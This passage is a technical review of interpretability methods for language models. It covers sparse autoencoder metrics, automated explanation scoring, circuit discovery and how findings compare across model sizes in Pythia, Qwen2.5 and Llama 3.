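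$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

$x$ is the original activation vector and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the two matrices and $b$ to minimize the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. Some other designs let the number of active features vary and penalize their total strength.

Researchers usually report three scores. Reconstruction error is the squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. The number of active features measures sparsity, and fewer is usually easier to interpret. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations:

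$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the intact model's loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ its loss with zeros in place of the activations.

Replacing activations with zeros damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features that recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. The damage from zeros can also differ between model sizes. If zeros add 5 nats to a small model's loss and 10 to a large one's, a reconstruction that adds 0.2 nats to each model's loss will score 96% on the small model and 98% on the large one.

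Low reconstruction error with few active features doesn't guarantee that the features are useful. An unlimited dictionary could hold a separate feature for every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction and explain nothing. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found that the Matryoshka design was slightly worse than others on the usual scores but much better at separating concepts. Its advantage grew with dictionary size, so a test on small dictionaries could underrate it.

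### How a language model scores an explanation

An auto-interpretability score takes four steps:

1. Collect passages in which the feature is active.
2. Ask a language model, the explainer, to describe what they have in common.
3. Give the description and new passages to a second model, the scorer, which predicts where the feature will be active.
4. Compare the predictions with the feature's real activity.

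The scorer's task depends on the method. In simulation, it predicts how active the feature is, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection, it decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether highlighted words are the ones that activate the feature. Detection and fuzzing are cheaper than simulation, and researchers often report them as AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its pipeline would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

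A high score doesn't always mean the explanation is right. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored well, because the simulation score rewards covering the feature's activity more than avoiding false positives. They warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. Random passages are a weak check on such an explanation, since few of them contain "stop".

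### Autoencoders trained on random models

If explanation scores measure what a model has learned, they should be much lower for a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using five Pythia sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the finished models and on three random versions of each: one with the weights from before the first training step, one with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one that was randomized the same way but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave each token in the trained model a new random embedding every time it appeared, which removed any consistent link between tokens and activations.

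A Llama model with 70 billion parameters explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. The control scored near chance, while the random models scored much closer to the trained ones. At 6.9 billion parameters, the results for trained and random models overlapped.

Features from random models can get good explanation scores because these models still respond consistently to the same token in the text, which requires no learned computation. In one randomized Pythia-6.9B, the passages that most activated one feature all activated it on the word "small". The explainer described the feature as adjectives of size or things described by their size, which is enough to predict much of its activity.

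One score that did help to separate trained from random models was token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activity that falls on token $t$,

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

A feature active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$, or about 2.1.

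| Version | Fuzzing score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | Rises in later layers |
| Random | Often similar to trained | Mostly low, with no similar rise |
| Control | Near chance | High in all layers |

Entropy alone doesn't distinguish the trained model, because the control also had high entropy. In Heap and colleagues' detailed results for Pythia-6.9B, a group of features with both high entropy and high explanation scores set the trained model apart. Loss recovered doesn't work as a test here, because a random model predicts text badly with or without the reconstruction.

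Explanation scores also failed to identify poor SAEs. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active features had clearly worse reconstruction, but their explanation scores were similar to those of the standard SAEs.

These results matter for any trend with size because explanation scores rose with model size in both trained and random models. Heap and colleagues suggest that scores rose because larger dictionaries contain more specific features, which are easier to identify. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the model's width, so dictionary size grew from about 33,000 features at 70 million parameters to about 262,000 at 6.9 billion.

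The gap between trained and random models was smaller at 6.9 billion parameters than at 70 million. In a made-up example, the trained model's score rises from 0.70 to 0.80 with size, while the random model's rises from 0.60 to 0.78. The trained model's score improves by 0.10, but its lead falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Most of the score, and most of its rise, would then not depend on training. This wouldn't mean that the larger model is less interpretable, because the test gives full credit for simple one-word features. A better comparison would count the features with both high entropy and a high explanation score in the trained and random models at each size.

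Scores fell in later layers of the models with up to 410 million parameters, but not in the 1-billion-parameter model. Comparing late layers would therefore show a stronger rise with model size than comparing early ones.

### How much the testing pipeline matters

Explanation scores also depend on the texts and models used for testing. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measures this by scoring roughly 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. The tests used four collections of text, five random draws of example passages, two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini), and three paraphrases of each explanation. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, the paper measures purity, which is how reliably a feature's strongest activity falls on passages that match the explanation.

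They summarized the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when the pipeline changes. An ICC of 1 means every feature's score stays the same, and 0 means a feature's score under one condition does not help predict its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

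| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | Pythia-160M | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| | Apertus-8B | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia-160M | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| | Apertus-8B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
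| Paraphrase | Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Changing the text collection produced about 35 times as much variance in simulation scores on Pythia as the stable differences between features did. Some of this variance may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code can't be tested well on Wikipedia. But scores also agreed poorly between the Pile and C4, which both contain general text. Paraphrasing the explanation had little effect, except on fuzzing, the score that Heap and colleagues mainly used.

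A low ICC doesn't always mean a noisy test. If a large model's features all score close to 0.9, they differ little from each other, so the ICC will be low even if each feature's score barely varies. Comparisons of ICCs across model sizes should therefore also report the variance within features.

Van der Ben and colleagues then compared these effects with the effect of architecture by testing three SAE designs. The pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than architecture on every metric and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance and architecture for less than 7%. Architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the text collection accounted for 50%.

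This warning applies more strongly to individual features than to averages. Features in different SAEs don't correspond to one another, so architecture can affect the comparison only through average scores. Most of the variance from the draw is probably noise in individual features, which would largely disappear in an average over 250 of them. However, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw often overlapped with the ten highest from another no more than expected by chance. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of the text collection. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four collections, so a comparison of model sizes should use the same texts throughout.

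Even with the same texts, the tests may cover different shares of each model's features. To find about 250 active features for each model, van der Ben and colleagues sampled 300 from the Pythia SAE but 2,000 from the Apertus one. On the Pile, 86% of the sampled Pythia features were active enough to score, compared with 12% of the sampled Apertus features. If frequently active features are easier to explain, this selection favours the larger model. Testing on more text would reduce the problem, but researchers should still report how many features were too rare to score.

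### Dictionary size and the error floor

Comparing SAEs across model sizes also requires a choice of dictionary size. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of SAEs trained on GPT-4:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is a floor that depends only on the number of active features. With 32 active features, the formula becomes approximately

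$$L(n,32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20.$$

| Features in dictionary | Reducible error | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Halving the reducible error takes about 71 times as many features. If the formula held beyond the sizes tested, lowering the total error from 0.30 to 0.25 would take about a billion features, and no dictionary could bring it below 0.20 without more active features.

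Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on a series of smaller models that shared GPT-4's design. With 32 active features, larger models needed bigger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. If a smaller model followed the formula above but had an exponent of 0.20 instead of 0.163, a dictionary of 131,072 features would give an error of 0.34 for that model and 0.42 for GPT-4. GPT-4 would need about 2 million features, 15 times as many, to match 0.34. Using the same dictionary size for both models therefore makes the larger one look harder to break into features, even though a bigger dictionary could close the gap.

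If the error floor also rises with model size, a bigger dictionary may not be enough to match models by error. A model with a floor of 0.27 could not reach an error of 0.25, so a researcher matching models at that error would have to allow more active features. Keeping the number of active features fixed also affects the comparison, because 32 active features is 6% of the width of the smallest Pythia model but only 0.6% of the width of the largest.

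Dictionary size can also affect explanation scores. Features in a small dictionary often split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025). A feature for punctuation might become separate features for commas and question marks, which are easier to describe. If larger models are given larger dictionaries, the average score could rise with model size because the dictionaries are larger. Training dictionaries of several sizes on each model would show whether a trend in explanation scores depends on dictionary size.

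The formula may not apply to other layers, because Gao and colleagues used only one, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 844 published SAEs covering every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. How quickly error fell with dictionary size varied between layers, and the geometry of the activations predicted this better than depth did. In tests on artificial data, the number of independent ways the activations could vary affected how quickly error fell, while their curvature affected how much error remained in the largest dictionary. Someone comparing one layer from each model could therefore mistake a difference between layers for an effect of model size.

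Most layers in that study had too few dictionary sizes to estimate a floor, and leaving the floor out changes the exponent a lot. Fitting a curve with no floor to errors generated from the GPT-4 formula at 16,384 and 65,536 features gives an exponent of 0.09 instead of 0.163. Two models with the same true exponent will appear to have different exponents when fitted this way if their floors differ.

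Larger dictionaries also need more training data. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed rose roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so eight times as many features took nearly four times as many tokens. The usual scores may not show that an SAE was trained on too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the final result with far less data, and explanation scores rose or fell with no consistent pattern, but the features were still changing. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched the 500-million-token version after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million.

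### Does interpretability get better or worse with size?

Early studies mostly found that explanation scores fell or stayed the same as the explained model grew. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons and tested how the size of the explained model affected the scores. According to Bau Lab's guide *Automated Interpretability*, the scores "plummet" as the explained model grows.

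The fall in scores could mean that neurons in larger models respond to more complicated mixtures of concepts. It could also reflect the limits of the explainer, since scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same name, GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote. The scores may be a weak basis for either conclusion. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among the most confident explanations. It also found that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the model's use of the concepts named in the explanations.

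*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could understand units in nine vision models and similarly found no benefit from larger models or datasets. The newest models appeared even less interpretable than older ones. Because people did the judging, automated explainers can't account for this result. The comparison covers only nine models with different designs, so it can't rule out a modest effect of size, but it shows no sign of a large improvement.

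In August 2026, the company Guide Labs reported the opposite trend for language models built to be interpretable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, added a module that routes most of a model's prediction through a set of concepts. More than 33,000 of these concepts have human-readable labels, and training teaches the model to recognize them. The team trained two kinds of model over a thousandfold range of computation and measured four properties:

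- how accurately the module detects labelled concepts;
- how little the labelled and unlabelled concepts overlap, measured by a loss;
- what share of the prediction comes from concepts of either kind;
- how well the words that each labelled concept promotes match its label, as rated by a language model from 1 to 5.

All four improved with computation, but the fits were modest. Computation alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variance. A formula with separate terms for parameters and training tokens explained 62% to 94%, though it also had five adjustable constants instead of three, for about 20 models of each kind. Madsen and colleagues used both formulas to predict the results for their 8-billion-parameter model:

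| Property | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share from concepts (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Match with label (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Both formulas predicted the fourth property, detection loss, almost exactly. For overlap, the 8-billion-parameter model did better than one formula predicted and worse than the other predicted, even though the second formula had fitted the smaller models more closely.

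The trend is also less surprising because training directly rewards the first three properties, so their improvement resembles the usual fall in training loss as models grow. The share from concepts includes unlabelled concepts, which outnumber labelled ones three to one, so it can rise without people understanding more of the prediction. The match with labels is the best evidence of the four because training doesn't directly reward it. According to the formula with separate terms, it improved mainly with the number of training tokens rather than model size.

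Part of the improvement with model size may come from the module's shrinking share of the model. The list of concepts stayed the same at every size, so the module made up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of the 8-billion-parameter one. Repeating the experiment with a list that grows with the model would help to separate this effect from that of model size.

More computation didn't improve every property within the largest training run. The match with labels peaked in the first third of pretraining, and the overlap loss rose sharply in the last third, reaching about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues blame the overlap on training schedules that hid too much of the text and relied too heavily on the model's own concept predictions. The problem hadn't appeared in their tests on smaller models.

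## Circuits: deciding whether two sizes use the same mechanism

A feature explanation describes one part of a model at a time, so researchers look for circuits to find out how the parts work together on a task. Two models of different sizes may give the same answer using different parts, so comparing their circuits requires deciding which differences count as a different mechanism.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

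Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually score this task by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. If "Mary" gets 15 and "John" gets 12, the logit difference is 3.

To find the parts responsible, researchers treat the model as a network. Its nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge joins two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. They also write a corrupted prompt that calls for the opposite answer, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". A basic search has five steps:

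1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but replace the activation on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Record how far the logit difference falls. A large fall means that the edge matters.
4. Repeat for the other edges and keep the most important ones as the candidate circuit.
5. Test the circuit by replacing the activations on every edge outside it at once.

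The last step gives the circuit's faithfulness. The MIB benchmark defines it as

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the intact model's score, $m(C)$ its score when only the circuit is intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ its score when every edge is corrupted. If these are 3, 1.8 and −3, faithfulness is 4.8/6, or 80%. Dividing 1.8 by 3 without subtracting the baseline would give 60%, so an 80% threshold means little without its formula.

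ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes each one whose corruption barely changes the output. This gets slower as models grow. EAP-IG is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the importance of every edge, and the number of passes it needs doesn't depend on the model's size.

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit is sufficient for the task. Other studies measure necessity by ablating heads (overwriting or zeroing their output) until the model fails. The two methods can give different head counts. If any one of ten heads can do the whole job, a circuit needs only one of them, but a researcher has to ablate all ten to break the behaviour. The reverse is true if each head does one essential step, because the circuit then needs all ten and ablating any one breaks the behaviour.

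### Five senses of "the same mechanism"

Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond. The examples below apply them to the John and Mary task.

| Sense | What the models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job | Both have heads that copy the right name |
| Developmental | When the parts appear in training | Those heads appear after a few billion tokens in both |
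| Positional | Where the parts are | Those heads are about halfway up both models |
| Relational | How the parts connect | In both, they depend on heads that detect the repeated name |
| Configurational | The geometry of the weights | Their weights occupy a similar region in both |

Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a plain-language account of the same work, calls function the most important of the five. A match in timing or position adds confidence, but two models can do the same job with parts that appear at different times or in different places.

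Two models can share a mechanism in one sense but not in another. In Pythia, Trott found that heads that attend to the previous token appeared at similar points in training across seeds and sizes, but the layer they appeared in was much less consistent. Their training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. But in the 14M model, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and the best layer varied even more between sizes.

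The correlations overstate how closely the timing agrees. Every curve starts near zero and rises at roughly the same stage, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Trott used 16 checkpoints, 12 of them from the first 1,000 steps, so the rise can be located only roughly, between steps 512 and 2,000. Learning rate warmup also ends during that period for all the Pythia models, so the shared timing may depend on the training schedule as well as the number of tokens. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, so the study doesn't test whether the mechanism is the same in the functional sense.

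### A similar algorithm across Pythia sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did test function. They used EAP-IG to find circuits throughout training in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The study covered four tasks:

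| Task | Example prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | A number above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" |

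Models of different sizes learned each task after similar numbers of training tokens, and the attention heads responsible for the behaviour also appeared at similar points in training. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. If B followed A earlier in the text, these heads predict B when A appears again. The heads that copy the right name in the John and Mary task emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the task.

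Larger models didn't always learn faster. On the John and Mary task, models with 410M to 2.8B parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned about as fast as the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues tested the behaviour of the 6.9B and 12B models but didn't search them for circuits, because the search would have taken too much compute.

For the John and Mary task, they also worked out what the circuit does:

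1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely.

Individual heads changed roles during training, but the algorithm stayed much the same. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12" lost that function just as another head took it up. The model's performance remained stable. A researcher who defined the mechanism as a list of heads, rather than by function, would have concluded that it had changed.

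Tigges and colleagues compared the algorithm across model sizes by ablating the heads identified for each of its steps. They then divided the effect by the effect of ablating every head that could influence that step. In the five models from 160M to 2.8B, the identified heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and for more than 70% at the final step. The main difference was that the 160M circuit had no duplicate-token heads.

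The evidence is strongest for the final step, where a head had to pass a specific test of copying or suppression. At the first step, heads qualified if their induction or duplicate-token score was above the model's average, though the researchers also inspected their attention patterns. Many heads are above average in any model, so even a set of heads unrelated to the mechanism could account for a sizeable share of the effect. Repeating the calculation with randomly chosen heads would give a null baseline.

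Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of nodes in the circuit was 0.72 for both the John and Mary task and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six model sizes, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the greater-than correlation is significant. The 70M model had the smallest circuits on the John and Mary task, but it never learned the task, so there was little behaviour for those circuits to explain.

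The search method may also have exaggerated the growth. Tigges and colleagues capped each circuit at 5% of the model's edges, which is 66 edges in Pythia-70M but about 4,000 in Pythia-1.4B, by the edge counts in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Any searches that hit the cap would therefore produce larger circuits in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also compared EAP-IG with ACDC on a copying task. To recover at least roughly half of the model's accuracy, EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC's circuit at 70M and five times as many at 1.4B. If EAP-IG's estimates are also worse for large models on these four tasks, circuits will appear to grow even if the true mechanism doesn't.

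All four tasks are simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which may allow several algorithms, could show different trends. They also studied only one model family. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared three model designs, all with about 1 billion parameters, and found different task circuits. A companion study reports that induction and previous-token circuits formed in all three within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. Models can therefore develop similar parts early in training and still combine them differently.

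### Counts and shares of heads

*Architecture, Not Scale* also compares model families, using Pythia and Qwen2.5. It measures necessity by ablating heads in order of importance until the model loses 80% of its performance. The table gives the number of heads this took in Pythia, with the share of all heads in brackets. The fact tests used either all the facts each model knew or only the 84 that all three models knew.

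| Model | Heads | John and Mary | Induction | Facts each model knew | Facts all three knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 (3.5%) | Over 20 | 135 (94%) | 135 (94%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 (0.5%) | 22 (5.7%) | 36 (9.4%) | 50 (13%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 (0.3%) | 28 (2.7%) | 4 (0.4%) | 93 (9.1%) |

The paper concludes that Pythia's induction circuit becomes more distributed as models grow, because breaking it took 22 heads at 1.4B and 28 at 6.9B. But those heads fell from 5.7% to 2.7% of the model's total, so the circuit became more concentrated relative to model size. The share measures how widely the model spreads a job, though the count is more useful to someone who has to inspect every head by hand. It would also help to report how many randomly chosen heads do the same damage.

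For factual recall, the choice of facts matters as much as the choice of unit. The count falls steadily from 135 to 4 with each model's own facts, but falls to 50 and then rises to 93 with the shared facts. The shares fall in both cases.

In Qwen2.5, the John and Mary task and factual recall each broke after a single ablation at all three sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Induction took two ablations in the smallest model and six in each of the others. These counts aren't directly comparable with Pythia's, because Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, so one ablation disables a group of six or seven heads.

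Counting individual heads changes the comparison between Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. On the John and Mary task, Qwen's single ablation disabled six heads, while two were enough in Pythia. On induction, Qwen's six ablations disabled up to 36 heads, depending on how many fell in the same group, compared with Pythia's 22. Qwen's circuit is clearly more concentrated only on factual recall, with six heads against Pythia's 36 or 50.

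A single point of failure isn't necessarily a circuit for the task. In both the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models, the first-layer group of heads whose ablation did the most damage to the John and Mary task was also the most damaging one to ablate for factual recall. That group may pass on basic information that almost any task needs. The paper's control ablated other heads and found no damage, but ablating this group on ordinary text would show whether the damage is specific to these tasks.

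The paper also reports a sudden change in factual recall between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters in Qwen2.5. Its results table lists the number of ablations for the 0.5B model as one, but the text gives both one and eight. If eight is correct, the circuit became much more concentrated as the model grew. If one is correct, the circuit mainly changed location, with the critical head moving from layer 4 to the first layer.

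Even with consistent counts, the study couldn't show that attention design caused the difference between families. The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and the study tested Pythia on sentence completion but Qwen2.5 on question answering. According to the paper, isolating the effect would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

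Its finding that Pythia-160M has no measurable induction circuit conflicts with two other studies. Tigges and colleagues found that the model's John and Mary circuit relies on induction heads, and in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* the model did very well on a copying task that also requires induction.

The conflict probably comes from the test. *Architecture, Not Scale* used sequences of random tokens in which only one token was repeated. Pythia-160M's loss on them was 7.7 nats worse than random guessing, so it typically gave the right token less than a two-thousandth of the probability it would get from guessing. A missing circuit would explain a result near chance, but not one this far below it. One head still put 67% of its attention in the right place. The model may have induction heads that fail to control its output on such unusual text, or the test may be faulty. Running the prompts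 from both studies through the same code would help settle this.

### Different edges, same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether circuits with different edges function differently. In its copying task, a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. The researchers varied only how common the prompt words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and one mixed set. They took three samples from each of these five sets and extracted a circuit for each sample in five Pythia models, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

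The edge counts in the table are the paper's average shares multiplied by the number of edges in each model. Overlap is the number of edges shared by the circuits for two samples from the same band, divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them.

| Model | Edges in model | Edges in circuit | Share | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 410 | 30.9% | 0.80 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 1,410 | 12.3% | 0.59 |
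| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 3,550 | 4.4% | 0.45 |
| Pythia-1.0B | 10,009 | 910 | 9.1% | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2,260 | 2.8% | 0.39 |

Here too, larger models tend to have circuits with more edges that make up a smaller share of the model. The 1.4B circuit has more than five times as many edges as the 70M circuit, but its share of the model is less than a tenth as large. Pythia-1.0B doesn't fit either trend because it has fewer layers and heads than its neighbours in size.

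Most of the fall in overlap remains after correcting for chance. If two circuits each contain a randomly chosen share $s$ of the edges, their expected overlap is about $s/(2-s)$, or 0.18 at 70M and 0.01 at 1.4B. Rescaling the scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1 gives 0.75 at 70M and 0.38 at 1.4B, so repeated searches still agree much less on the larger model.

The circuits nevertheless performed almost the same function. A circuit from one sample was about as accurate on another sample from the same band (ratios of 0.99 to 1.02). Edges found in only one condition's circuit helped the model 81% to 97% as much on the other conditions as on their own. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions' circuits recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

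The 70M model is the exception. The researchers left it out of the core estimate because its low task accuracy made the figure unstable. It also had the lowest figure, 81%, for how much condition-specific edges helped elsewhere. They suggest this may come from a noisier search rather than a different mechanism.

To check that these tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall one from a memorized table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model. In those models, the circuits for the two rules overlapped little (0.21), and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a clear difference in a small model, although mechanisms in a large pretrained model may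 be harder to separate.

Each of these comparisons is within one model size, so they show how much circuits can vary when the mechanism stays the same, but not that two sizes share a mechanism. Circuits from repeated searches of one 1.4B model had an overlap of only 0.39, so finding a different set of edges in another model is poor evidence that it uses a different mechanism.

Tigges and colleagues found that circuits in larger models were more stable from one checkpoint to the next. This doesn't necessarily contradict the fall in overlap, because they compared nodes rather than edges. A head stays in a circuit as long as any one of its edges does, so the nodes can be stable while the edges change.

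The scoring method can reverse a trend with size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also tested a stricter core of only the edges found in all five conditions. Edge-level scoring keeps only those edges intact, while the more common source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any node that contributes an edge to the core.

| Model | Core's accuracy, edge level | Core's accuracy, source level |
|---|---|---|
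| Pythia-70M | About 0.30 | About 0.51 |
| Pythia-1.4B | About 0.12 | About 0.97 |

The core works less well in the larger model when scored at edge level, but looks almost perfect there when scored at source level. The gap between the two scores grows from about 22 percentage points in the smaller model to 85 in the larger, because source-level scoring restores many connections that the search had rejected. Researchers who used source-level scores could conclude that a small set of edges explains large models better than small ones, when most of the accuracy came from edges outside the set.

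Pooling model sizes can also create a false relationship. With all five models pooled, the share of a circuit's edges common to every condition correlated at 0.96 with the circuit's share of the model. Within individual models, the correlation averaged 0.01.

### Carrying a circuit from a small model to a large one

Edges in two models of different sizes have no natural one-to-one match, so nobody can simply copy a circuit from one to the other. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, trained a map between them instead. They begin with a list of importance scores, $s_S$, for the heads and MLPs of the small model on one task. A learned matrix $W$ turns these into a score for each part of the large model, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts each score to a number between 0 and 1:

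$$m = \sigma(s_S W).$$

Each part of the large model then receives a mixture of its activations from the original and corrupted prompts:

$$\tilde A_j = m_j A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_j)A_j^{\text{corrupt}}.$$

Training adjusts $W$ so that the large model's output stays close to normal, with a penalty for keeping too many parts intact. This involves running the large model many times but doesn't require a known circuit for it.

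Shao and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with six tasks. They measured faithfulness while keeping different shares of the highest-scoring parts, then took the area under the curve. The table shows their results for a multiple-choice task, using the best of their training setups for each pair. "Direct" means they calculated the scores on the large model itself. Recovery is the transferred score divided by the direct one. The last column shows recovery after subtracting the score of a random map from both.

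| Small and large model | Random | Transferred | Direct | Recovery as published (%) | Recovery above random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103 | 105 |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50 | 34 |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33 | 14 |
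| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29 | 6 |

On this task, transfer worked fully only from the 1B to the 3B Llama model, and hardly at all in Qwen2.5. Within Llama 3, transfer to the 8B model fell short relative to the direct method because the direct score was much higher there than on the 3B model. The transferred circuit's own score stayed near 0.5 as the gap in size grew. On three of the six tasks, the direct method scored no more than 0.28 on the 3B model, barely above random, so its score there is easy to match.

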